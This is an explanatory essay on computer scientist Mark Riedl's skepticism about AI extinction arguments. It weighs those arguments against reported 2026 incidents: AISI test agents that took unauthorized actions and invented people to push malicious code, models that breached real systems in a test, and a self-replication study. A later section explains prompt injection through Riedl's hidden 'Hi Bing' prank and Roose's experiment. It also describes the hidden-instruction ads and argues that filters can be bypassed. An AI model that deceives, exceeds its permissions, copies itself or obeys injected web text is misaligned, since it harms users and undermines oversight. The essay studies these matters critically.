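# Mark Riedl's public skepticism about AI doom scenarios

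## Who is Mark Riedl, and what is the dispute about AI and extinction?

Mark Riedl is a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta. He works on AI that tells stories, AI that can explain its decisions, and software agents that behave safely. He also comments on AI news on X (formerly Twitter) and Bluesky. In some posts, he expresses doubt about doom scenarios, which are accounts of how advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently wreck humanity's prospects. Researchers call the danger of such an outcome an existential risk.

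Experts disagree widely about how large that risk is. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, thinks it is effectively zero.

### Riedl's work

Riedl earned his doctorate at North Carolina State University in 2004 and spent three years at the University of Southern California, where he built training systems in the form of interactive stories. He moved to Georgia Tech in 2007, according to Georgia Tech's *Mark Riedl*. He now holds an endowed chair in AI there and directs the university's Machine Learning Center, according to the biography on his lab's site.

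Riedl's first research subject was stories, and they remain one of his main ones. In November 2025, a conference on AI and games gave its first test-of-time award to a 2005 paper by Riedl and his doctoral adviser, Michael Young, according to Georgia Tech's *Professor Earns Test-of-Time Award at AI and Computer Gaming Conference* (2025). The paper dealt with stories in which a player can act. Later events in a plot depend on conditions that earlier events set up, and a player who can act freely can destroy one of those conditions, for example by killing a character who was going to hand over a key later. When he received the award, Riedl said that game designers still struggle to balance a coherent story against the player's control.

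His recent work also includes mechanistic interpretability (working out what the internal parts of an AI model do) and teaching virtual agents to behave safely. His College of Computing page also lists the question of who is legally liable for what an AI agent does. His lab's site, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Lab*, groups value alignment and the mitigation of algorithmic harms under "Responsible AI". His Bluesky profile lists both safety and ethics, terms that often refer to rival camps. AI safety aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, often focusing on loss of control over advanced ones, while AI ethics deals with moral and social effects, often those of systems already in use.

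Reporters regularly ask Riedl for comment. Georgia Tech's list of his press appearances covers topics from election deepfakes to whether *The Terminator* could really happen. *Fascinating*, which Georgia Tech published on December 1, 2026, connects him with a Star Trek convention panel about AI in Hollywood.

### The argument for extinction

In outline, the argument is that AI systems will become far more capable than people, that their goals will differ from ours, and that we will not be able to correct them when we find out. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out a longer version, which gives reasons for the second and third claims.

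The argument that AI could cause extinction begins with the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food became inedible. An AI system that pursues a stated goal literally could go wrong in the same way. The next claim is that almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep running, gather resources and protect the goal from change, because a system that is switched off or reprogrammed cannot finish its task. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, and it does not require the system to be malicious or to fear death.

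If AI can help build better AI, which helps build still better AI (recursive self-improvement), a system might quickly go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly every task. People would at some point notice that the system's goals were wrong and try to shut it down or retrain it. The system would have a reason to resist and would probably succeed, because it would be much better at planning and persuasion.

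Some versions of the argument don't require the sudden jump. In one, from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, people build systems that pursue goals on their own, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and select the systems for competence until the systems control most of the future. This could happen quickly or slowly. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) reduces the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper classifies the possible ways of surviving by which premise fails.

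Because all three steps have to hold, their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each step even odds, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a one in eight chance of extinction, which is a frightening number for a person who doubts every step. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of the field, has at different times spoken of a 10% chance within 20 years and of a risk above 50%, according to *The Problem*, an essay that argues for the danger. To dismiss the risk rather than just lower their estimate of it, a skeptic has to be quite sure that at least one particular step fails.

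Even then, the skeptic has answered only the argument about AI with goals of its own. Swoboda and colleagues also describe existential risk from accidents and misuse, such as people using AI to design a pathogen. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people find rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk, when the underlying danger is the power that superintelligent AI would give to whoever has it.

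### What the skeptics deny

Skeptics about feasibility reject the first step. One is the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport, as the title of *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* shows. Julian Togelius, who works on AI and games at New York University, calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, a convenient fiction, according to NYU's *AGI's ETA*. Field asked 111 people with machine-learning experience whether existing methods could produce AGI, which the survey defined more strictly as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% agreed. The answers date from early 2025 at the latest, and AI has advanced a lot since, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say today. Skeptics of this kind can still worry about AI. Newport, for example, blames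 the laboratories' pursuit of superintelligence for reckless experiments and wants outside intervention.

A second group, which includes LeCun, accepts that very capable systems may arrive but denies that they will arrive too fast for repairs. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares the reasoning LeCun gave on Lex Fridman's podcast with Yampolskiy's. LeCun expects gradual progress, with each breakthrough spreading quickly through the industry and defenses developing alongside attacks, much as spam filters did. Yampolskiy answers that an existential failure allows no second attempt. The main question is whether people could recover from the first serious failure. The long history of countermeasures is good evidence for LeCun's view if they could, but has little bearing otherwise.

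Other skeptics accept that AI could become very powerful but doubt that it would cause extinction. They think the second or third step is unlikely, either because engineers design AI systems and so need not give them the drives that evolution gave animals, or because people can always turn the systems off. In Field's survey, 37% of respondents agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. 51% expected drives toward self-preservation and control to emerge in advanced systems.

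Swoboda and colleagues describe a more careful version of the confidence in the off switch, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. According to this argument, a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy ran without them, and people could refuse to go further at many points along the way. Swoboda and colleagues reply that intervening at any checkpoint after a superintelligence exists would require people to outwit something that is, by definition, better than they are at planning and manipulation. This reply relies heavily on the definition, which doesn't establish that these abilities would overcome a physical shortage of power or hardware. Still, the reply makes the earliest checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system at all, the most important one.

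Some safety researchers support the skeptics about loss of control where current systems are concerned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges current abilities still insufficient for a loss of control, but finds growing evidence of abilities that could undermine control, including evading oversight, seizing computing resources and carrying out cyberattacks. The open question is therefore about later systems and how much warning people will get as these abilities grow.

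Finally, some people object to the priority the risk receives, without necessarily denying any step in the argument for it. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards talk of existential threats as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies, and others say it draws attention from misinformation, privacy violations and biased systems. Swoboda and colleagues find this claim of distraction largely unsupported, since politicians kept passing laws about deepfakes and other present harms while talk of extinction grew. Their evidence is suggestive at best, because it cannot show how many such laws would have passed otherwise. One co-author, Risto Uuk, also works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology.

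Rather little of this dispute seems to be a clash of values. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the arguments about AI from hundreds of podcast conversations and to compare optimists with pessimists on existential risk. They classified some disagreements as root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. About 40% of these concerned causes, 26% concerned forecasts, and only 11% concerned what is good or bad. However, the sample is limited to one podcast's guests, and may have included few people who argue over priority, a dispute that is partly about whose suffering should count first.

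A skeptic can also belong to more than one group, or work on safety despite being skeptical. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Only one in ten of those invited responded, so the exact share is unreliable, but the combination is evidently common. It is a natural combination for Riedl, a professor who trains agents to behave safely and doubts stories of doom.

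### The letter and the statement of 2023

Two documents brought the dispute into the news in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The first was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest large language model (an AI system trained on text to predict and produce language). The letter has 31,810 signatures. It mixed the concerns of both camps, asking whether machines should flood people with propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs, and whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Its first citation is a paper Gebru co-wrote on the dangers of large language models.

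Critics soon accused the organizers of feeding hype and ignoring present harms. They replied in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power also deserve work, and that the two sets of problems are not mutually exclusive.

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, which made it easy for people with different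 worries to sign and left doubters little to examine. The education company DeepLearning.AI published a response, *Existential risk I don't get it*, by a doubter who could not see how AI would cause extinction and planned to ask some of the people who thought it could.

No available record shows that Riedl signed either document. That is weak evidence of his opinion, since people decline to sign things for many reasons and some never see them in time. His name on an early copy of the pause letter would also have been weak evidence, because pranksters added false names before the organizers tightened their checks.

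### The record of his posts

The evidence for Riedl's view of the argument is mostly his own short posts, and only some of them are available. One third-party archive lists 47 of his posts on X, the last from October 2024, and includes only posts that react to news stories. Other pages preserve some of his Bluesky posts from 2025 and 2026.

Such a collection is good evidence that he wrote certain words on a certain day about a certain story. If he raises the same objection to unrelated stories months apart, he probably believes it and isn't just joking. But the collection doesn't reliably show how much he thought about each topic. In a month when newspapers wrote about extinction, his replies would be about extinction too, whatever else was on his mind, so a count of topics would mostly reflect newspaper coverage. He may also have conceded a point in a post that answered no article and that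 nobody archived. Comparing the X posts with the later Bluesky ones is risky too, because an apparent change of mind could come from a change in who was saving the posts.

Short posts also leave out reasons. Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of the conclusions in their podcast material rested on at least one unstated premise, even though those were long conversations. A thirty-word post will usually omit more. Someone who mocks a doom scenario in a post could think superintelligence is impossible, or could think it is possible but find that particular scenario silly. The news story Riedl was responding to sometimes makes clear which he meant. When it doesn't, one long interview and his published research are better sources, because he had room to explain himself in them.

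## What has Riedl said about superintelligence and loss of control, and do his objections hold?

Riedl's surviving posts on superintelligence and loss of control run from May 2023 to about October 2026. In them, he objects that doom scenarios use vague terms, that people imagine more than the evidence supports, and that the scenarios need several assumptions to hold at once. But in January 2024 he also called deceptive AI agents inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with simply dismissing the risk.

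### Posts from 2023 and 2024

On May 22, 2023, three leaders of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that within ten years AI might outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They called for an international authority, modeled on the one for nuclear energy, to inspect any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. Projects below the threshold would need no licenses or audits. That month Riedl asked on X which capabilities OpenAI meant, and which behavior would count as safe or unsafe.

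In June, two weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, MIT Technology Review ran Heaven's article *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*. Riedl welcomed it and said he had asked not to be quoted in it. Heaven quoted people who scoffed at the fear, including LeCun, but he also quoted Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center that released the statement. We therefore can't tell from Riedl's approval of the article whose reasoning he shared.

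On July 5 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend and value. The team was to work on this for systems smarter than people, which OpenAI thought might arrive within the decade (Capelouto, 2023, *What experts make of OpenAI's efforts to tackle 'superintelligence'*). Riedl joked about a "new buzzword". The joke is consistent with his question from May, but it is about vocabulary, and someone who takes the danger seriously could have made it too.

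In the January 2024 post, by contrast, Riedl said that he had helped warn DARPA, the US military's research agency, that deceptive AI agents were possible and inevitable. He therefore accepts one part of many doom scenarios, that AI agents will deceive. This doesn't commit him to any whole scenario, because an agent can deceive without trying to escape anyone's control, as a poker program does when it bluffs. But if agents will sometimes deceive, people can't keep control of them just by asking what they are doing.

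### Posts from 2026

By 2026, much of the news about AI concerned recursive self-improvement and agents that had done things nobody asked for. On June 4, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay warning that AI might design its own successors before most institutions could prepare. Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, and to verify that every leading laboratory had done so.

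Riedl called the essay "fine", but he complained on Bluesky that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Scientific American quoted the remark in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. These comments suggest that he minded the publicity around the idea more than Anthropic's argument for it. Companies did rush to adopt the term. OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened a laboratory named after it, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

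In July and again in August, Riedl posted about AI agents that had breached outside systems during tests. The July case involved Claude models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test environment online, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

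In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether small AI models could copy themselves from one cheap household device to another. Around October, Riedl commented on the study: "Not impossible. Not likely."

### Are the terms too vague?

Riedl's question to OpenAI in May 2023 was a good one. The proposed authority would have tested projects for compliance with safety standards, and an inspector can't do that until someone writes down what a system must or must not do. OpenAI's partial answer was to track computing power and energy. An inspector can measure these inputs, but they don't show what a system can do. OpenAI also conceded that nobody yet knew how to make a superintelligence safe. Even the organizers of the extinction statement avoided the phrase "existential risk" because, Hendrycks told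 Heaven, people take it to mean different things.

Since then, researchers have replaced some of the vague terms with tests. For example, RepliBench, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides the ability to replicate without human control into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing copies on other computers, and keeping them running for a long time. The researchers gave five leading models 86 tasks. They found no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly. This is the kind of answer Riedl asked for, since it specifies a capability and lets anyone check which parts of it a model has.

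Such tests can become unable to measure newer models, though, and a threshold is of little use if the test for it stops working just below it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that one Claude model could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

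"Recursive self-improvement" has the same weakness that "superintelligence" had in 2023. Anthropic used the term for AI that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and wrote that this had not happened yet. Others use it for any AI that helps people build better AI, which is already happening. A reader who learns that recursive self-improvement has begun could picture a machine redesigning itself overnight when in fact engineers are writing code faster. Riedl's complaint about a hype train is fair to this extent.

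This vagueness doesn't make the danger smaller. Governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on exactly how many infections make one. Vagueness is a strong objection to a law or a company announcement, which needs a definite threshold, but it is a weak objection to the claim that AI may become hard to control.

### Has imagination run ahead of the evidence?

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, told Heaven in 2023 that there was no more evidence of existential risk from AI than there had been in 1950. Riedl's complaint about hype is similar but milder, and it was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now.

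Recursive self-improvement is supposed to be the fast route to superintelligence. In its June essay, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, and that a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Neither number measures progress in AI, and Anthropic conceded that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that such figures showed a helpful technology, not "a great leap".

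Anthropic's experiments with AI agents doing research are more relevant. In one, the agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results after about a week of work, and the agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

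Choosing what to do next seems to be harder for the models. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, and asked several models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The models can therefore help catch mistakes, but they can't yet replace a good researcher.

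All of this came from a company that had just filed to go public, so the later assessment by outsiders is stronger evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the question, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

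The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 times the earlier pace, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included, as Lorica notes. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation. Still, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. In this case the evidence showed more than informed people had imagined, which is the reverse of Riedl's complaint.

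Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, also says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That goes well beyond METR's figures. Doubling the pace of tasks with clear answers doesn't show that AI can decide which questions are worth asking, and speeding up one stage of the work often moves the delay to another. Anthropic had already found that its engineers couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it, and it thought the most likely future was one in which people continue to set the direction. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that conclusion.

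METR was also more cautious about danger than about speed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

The evidence about agents that misbehave has changed more since 2023 than the evidence about self-improvement. On July 28, 2026, AISI noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems during a test of hacking skills. It had run the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer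 refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing a hard task, which supports Riedl's warning to DARPA. The deception is also an example of the second step in the extinction argument, where a system with an ordinary goal takes harmful actions because they help it reach that goal.

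The example is limited. AISI gave the agents internet access on purpose and switched off filters that protect the public versions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not determine how far the agents believed the people they were deceiving were real. The agents did not try to break out of the isolated computers they were running on. They used bad means to pursue their assigned task, and nothing in the results shows an AI seeking power for itself.

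The skeptics' demand for evidence has had some effect. Researchers have now observed several components of a loss of control, at small scale and under artificial conditions, but the catastrophe itself is still a forecast. It will remain one until it happens, so people who worry about extinction don't accept that one should wait for proof. Their reply is convincing only if researchers keep finding these components when they look for them, as they have so far.

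### Do the scenarios assume too much?

Riedl's verdict on self-replication fits the objection that many things would have to go wrong together. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, small by current standards, could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that a larger model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, spread to all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman calculated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. They expected a self-copying program to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over a period of days, but to be hard to stop because there would be no central place to switch it off.

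Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed" because the researchers had told the programs to spread and had required no login on the target machines. For a real outbreak, a model small enough for cheap devices would have to manage the whole process, enough real devices would have to be as open as the ones in the test, somebody would have to release the program (or a model would have to start spreading on its own), and the copies would have to multiply faster than people removed them. Even then, the result might be a persistent nuisance rather than a threat to humanity.

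For example, if a scenario needs three independent assumptions, and each has a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. A person who finds each assumption fairly plausible may think the whole scenario is equally plausible, and so overestimate its probability about tenfold.

Now suppose there are 25 independent opportunities for such a scenario, which could be different models, companies or years, each with the same 2.7% chance. Each has a 97.3% chance of coming to nothing, so the chance that all 25 do is 0.973^25, or about 50%. The chance that the scenario happens at least once is therefore also about 50%.

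A skeptic can conclude from the first calculation that each doom scenario is unlikely, however vivid. Someone who worries about AI can agree about each of 25 scenarios and still think a disaster is as likely as not. Refuting scenarios one at a time therefore doesn't settle the matter. Inventing more of them doesn't either, because a new scenario adds to the total risk only if its own chance is more than negligible.

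The result depends heavily on whether the opportunities and the assumptions are independent. If one of the three assumptions, such as whether small models can ever replicate reliably, is either true for all 25 opportunities or false for all of them, and only the other two vary, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 50% to about 27%. If all three are shared, it stays at 2.7% however many opportunities there are. People may also repair the weakness after early failures, which lowers the odds for later attempts. But dependence between the assumptions can raise the risk. If the truth of the first assumption lifts the chance of each of the others from 30% to 60%, a single scenario has a chance of 10.8%, four times the original figure. A more capable model could have this effect, since the ability to plan helps with every step.

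AISI's results show both kinds of dependence. Nine of the 10 runs with unauthorized actions involved a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, which misbehaved in about a fifth of its 43 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one agent, so counting them as 19 separate warnings would exaggerate the evidence. But one agent also left behind material that later agents found and used, so one failure made the next more likely.

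"Not impossible. Not likely." doesn't specify a time period or a number of attempts. It is a reasonable judgment of whether a given small model will soon spread out of control, and it doesn't contradict Zhou and Freeman, who wrote about what models may be able to do, not how probable an outbreak is. But applying it to every model released over the next ten years would require a reason to think that the same obstacle will stop nearly all of them.

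## Which harms does Riedl stress, and what does human-centered design offer against them?

As a prank in early 2023, Riedl added a line to his academic profile page in white text on a white background, where human visitors wouldn't see it. He began it with "Hi Bing. This is very important" and asked Bing to mention his expertise in time travel. The programmer Simon Willison reported in *Prompt injection* (2023) that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was soon telling people who asked about Riedl that he was a time travel expert. The trick is a form of prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI will read it so that the AI treats it as an instruction.

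Bing had stopped giving this answer by the following spring, according to *It's the End of the Web as We Know It* (2024). But in May 2024 Riedl reported that the trick worked on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results.

That August, technology columnist Kevin Roose described a larger experiment in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot’s Mind?* (2024). He had written in 2023 about a disturbing conversation with Bing's chatbot, and he suspected that the publicity had led other chatbots to describe him unfavorably. On experts' advice, he put flattering text on his website, some of it invisible. Within days chatbots were praising him, though he couldn't rule out coincidence, according to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*. As a test, he had also hidden a claim that he won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages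 on the moon. ChatGPT repeated it but labeled it humorous and untrue.

Riedl's known part in this was to comment on it. "Chatbots are highly suggestible," he told Roose, adding that text which a model memorizes from the internet is "memorialized in the language model". That describes text a model learns during training. A search chatbot can also get text when someone asks a question, by fetching web pages and pasting their contents into the prompt (the text the model responds to). Willison's explanation of Riedl's prank, that Bing pasted in the page, fits better than the training-data explanation in *It’s the End of the Web as We Know It*, because Bing picked up the note quickly and companies don't retrain large models every few days. Roose's results probably came mostly from pasted text too.

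### Why a model follows text on a web page

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nothing in the sequence marks which parts are the developer's instructions and which are material to read, as Rijo explains in *Explaining prompt injection* (2026). If Microsoft tells the model to answer from search results and one result contains an instruction, the model receives both as text. Companies have trained it to follow instructions, so it may follow either.

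Willison showed this with a program that prompted a model to translate the user's text into French. He typed a request for pirate English instead and got it. GPT-4 had a separate place for developers' instructions, but Willison got around it by typing text that looked like a new set of those instructions.

Developers can filter out suspicious text or tell the model to ignore any orders it finds in a document. These measures make an attack less likely to work but can't guarantee that it will fail, as Willison later explained in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. A filter that stops 95% of attacks might be good enough against random errors, but attackers deliberately look for the other 5%, and once one of them finds a way through, others can copy it.

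Riedl's prank shows that a stranger with no access to Microsoft's systems could write one sentence and change what its product told the public. It is weaker evidence about contested subjects such as climate change, because a search on those leads to thousands of competing pages, while a search for a professor's name leads to his own. The damage was trivial because the chatbot could only produce text. Willison described a more harmful case, an assistant that can read and send email. A stranger could email it an instruction to forward its owner's most interesting messages and then delete them.

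Companies now use versions of the trick commercially. Some hide instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons, and clicking one tells the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026). This is worse than Riedl's note in one respect, because the instruction can stay in the assistant's memory and affect later conversations. Microsoft has added protections to its Copilot assistant. Criminals are also developing injection tools aimed at AI agents, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

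Nobody has a complete defense against prompt injection. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a review of 100 agents already in use, in which only 11% withstood a single hostile document. That figure depends on what the reviewers counted as a failure, and it doesn't show how often real attackers succeed. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one thousands of times.

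The blog post *The game theory of prompt injections* (2023) quoted Willison's account of the prank and called such attacks "some of the problems to actually worry about". The word "actually" implies a contrast with more speculative fears, but prompt injection is connected to those fears. The extinction argument concerns a system that resists its owner's instructions, and an owner also loses control of a system that accepts instructions from anyone, which is why prompt injection works. Whoever hijacks a very capable agent gains the use of its abilities.

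### Advertising, military use and "some bad things"

Riedl has also posted about harms that companies choose to risk. His subjects included advertising and misinformation in Bing Chat in March 2023, and OpenAI's decision to drop its ban on military use of its models in January 2024. Around October 2026, he posted about a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about accepting "some bad things". None of these subjects requires an AI with goals of its own. But the posts are reactions to the news, and they don't rank these harms against others.

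The post about advertising was early. Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping chatbot now carry ads, and in January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test them in the free version of ChatGPT, according to *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026). Altman had once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling". The essay predicts that AI companies will profit by manipulating their users on behalf of advertisers, though this is still a prediction. Clearly labeled ads are a familiar and fairly manageable problem, but a paid recommendation that looks like the chatbot's own judgment would be harder to deal with, because users wouldn't know to discount it.

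### What Riedl means by human-centered AI

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Riedl (2019) defines human-centered AI as a design perspective that treats an AI system as part of a larger system that includes its users, its operators and the people nearby. He says the AI should be able to understand people and help people understand it.

Riedl illustrates the first harm with a robot that a sick person sends to a pharmacy to get a prescription drug as quickly as possible. The robot does exactly what it was asked, but robs the pharmacy by taking the drug from behind the counter and bringing it home. This is a small-scale version of the King Midas problem from the extinction argument. Riedl blames the instruction, which left out what any person would have known. He proposes giving machines common sense about social conventions, partly by training them on stories.

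The second ability matters because non-experts try to infer a machine's reasoning as they would a person's, and often get it wrong. Riedl argues that when a system does something unexpected, they mostly want "remedy", a way to correct the failure or seek compensation for it, rather than a look at the system's inner workings. To get a remedy, they first need to know what went wrong.

Other researchers use the term more broadly. James Landay wants AI centered on users, communities and society, according to *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023). The difference matters for the harms in Riedl's posts because a system that understands people and explains itself could still serve an army, and a chatbot that understands what people want would be better at selling to them. Riedl's two abilities address misunderstandings between people and machines, but they do much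 less about a company whose interests conflict with its users'.

### Explanations that sound human

Riedl and his colleagues worked on the second ability using *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river full of logs. A program that learns the game by trial and error picks its moves by estimating future reward, and a list of those estimates is no use to most people. In *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), the team instead trained a neural network to produce what a person might have said when making the same move.

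Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud and matched their remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to write rules that could generate a suitable remark for any situation in the game. They then trained a network of the kind used for translating languages to produce a sentence from a move and the board before and after it. On examples the network hadn't seen, its sentence matched the right rule between 69% and 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always choosing the most common kind of remark would have been right at most 20% of the time.

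Fifty-three adults imagined that they were trapped in a protective dome and relied on robots to fetch their food. They watched three robots behave identically. One gave human-sounding reasons, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. The adults were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons, and one wrote that this robot "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

In a larger follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues collected more than 2,000 remarks from 60 players and trained a network directly on them. One version of the network saw only the squares around the frog, and the other saw the whole board. A group of 128 people rated the explanations for five moves on, for example, whether they justified the move and inspired confidence. Both versions scored higher than remarks picked at random, which the researchers admitted was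 a low bar, but lower than the best human remarks. When 65 other people compared the two versions, 48 had more confidence in the whole-board explanations and 15 in the others.

A plausible explanation may not describe the agent's real computation. The researchers concede this in both papers, and write that they gave up accuracy about the agent's decisions in exchange for speed. Neither study tested whether the explanations were true of an agent. The 2017 accuracy score measured agreement with what a person would say, and the moves that people rated in 2019 came from human players. People's preference for the whole-board explanations makes this problem more serious. The researchers had found that an agent could learn to play well while seeing only the area around the frog. A whole-board explanation could justify such an agent's move by pointing to a log that the agent never saw, and people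 would probably prefer that explanation.

Riedl argues that people do this too. Nobody observes their own neurons, so we make up a reasonable story about why we acted, and others accept it knowing that it isn't exact. The comparison is limited because a person's story at least comes from the person who acted, whereas here a second network generates the story from the remarks of strangers. Such explanations also fit badly with Riedl's own idea of remedy. Someone who wants to fix a failure has to know whether a sensor broke or the training data was biased, and a friendly but wrong answer leads to the wrong repair.

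Riedl acknowledged this difficulty in 2019, asking when it is appropriate to explain one black box with another and how wrong explanations affect trust. He expected rationales to be only one technique among several. A simpler kind of explanation would work better for prompt injection. Willison proposed that chatbots show users the text that went into the prompt. Anyone who saw the line about time travel would have understood at once why the chatbot answered as it did.

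### What alignment training lacks

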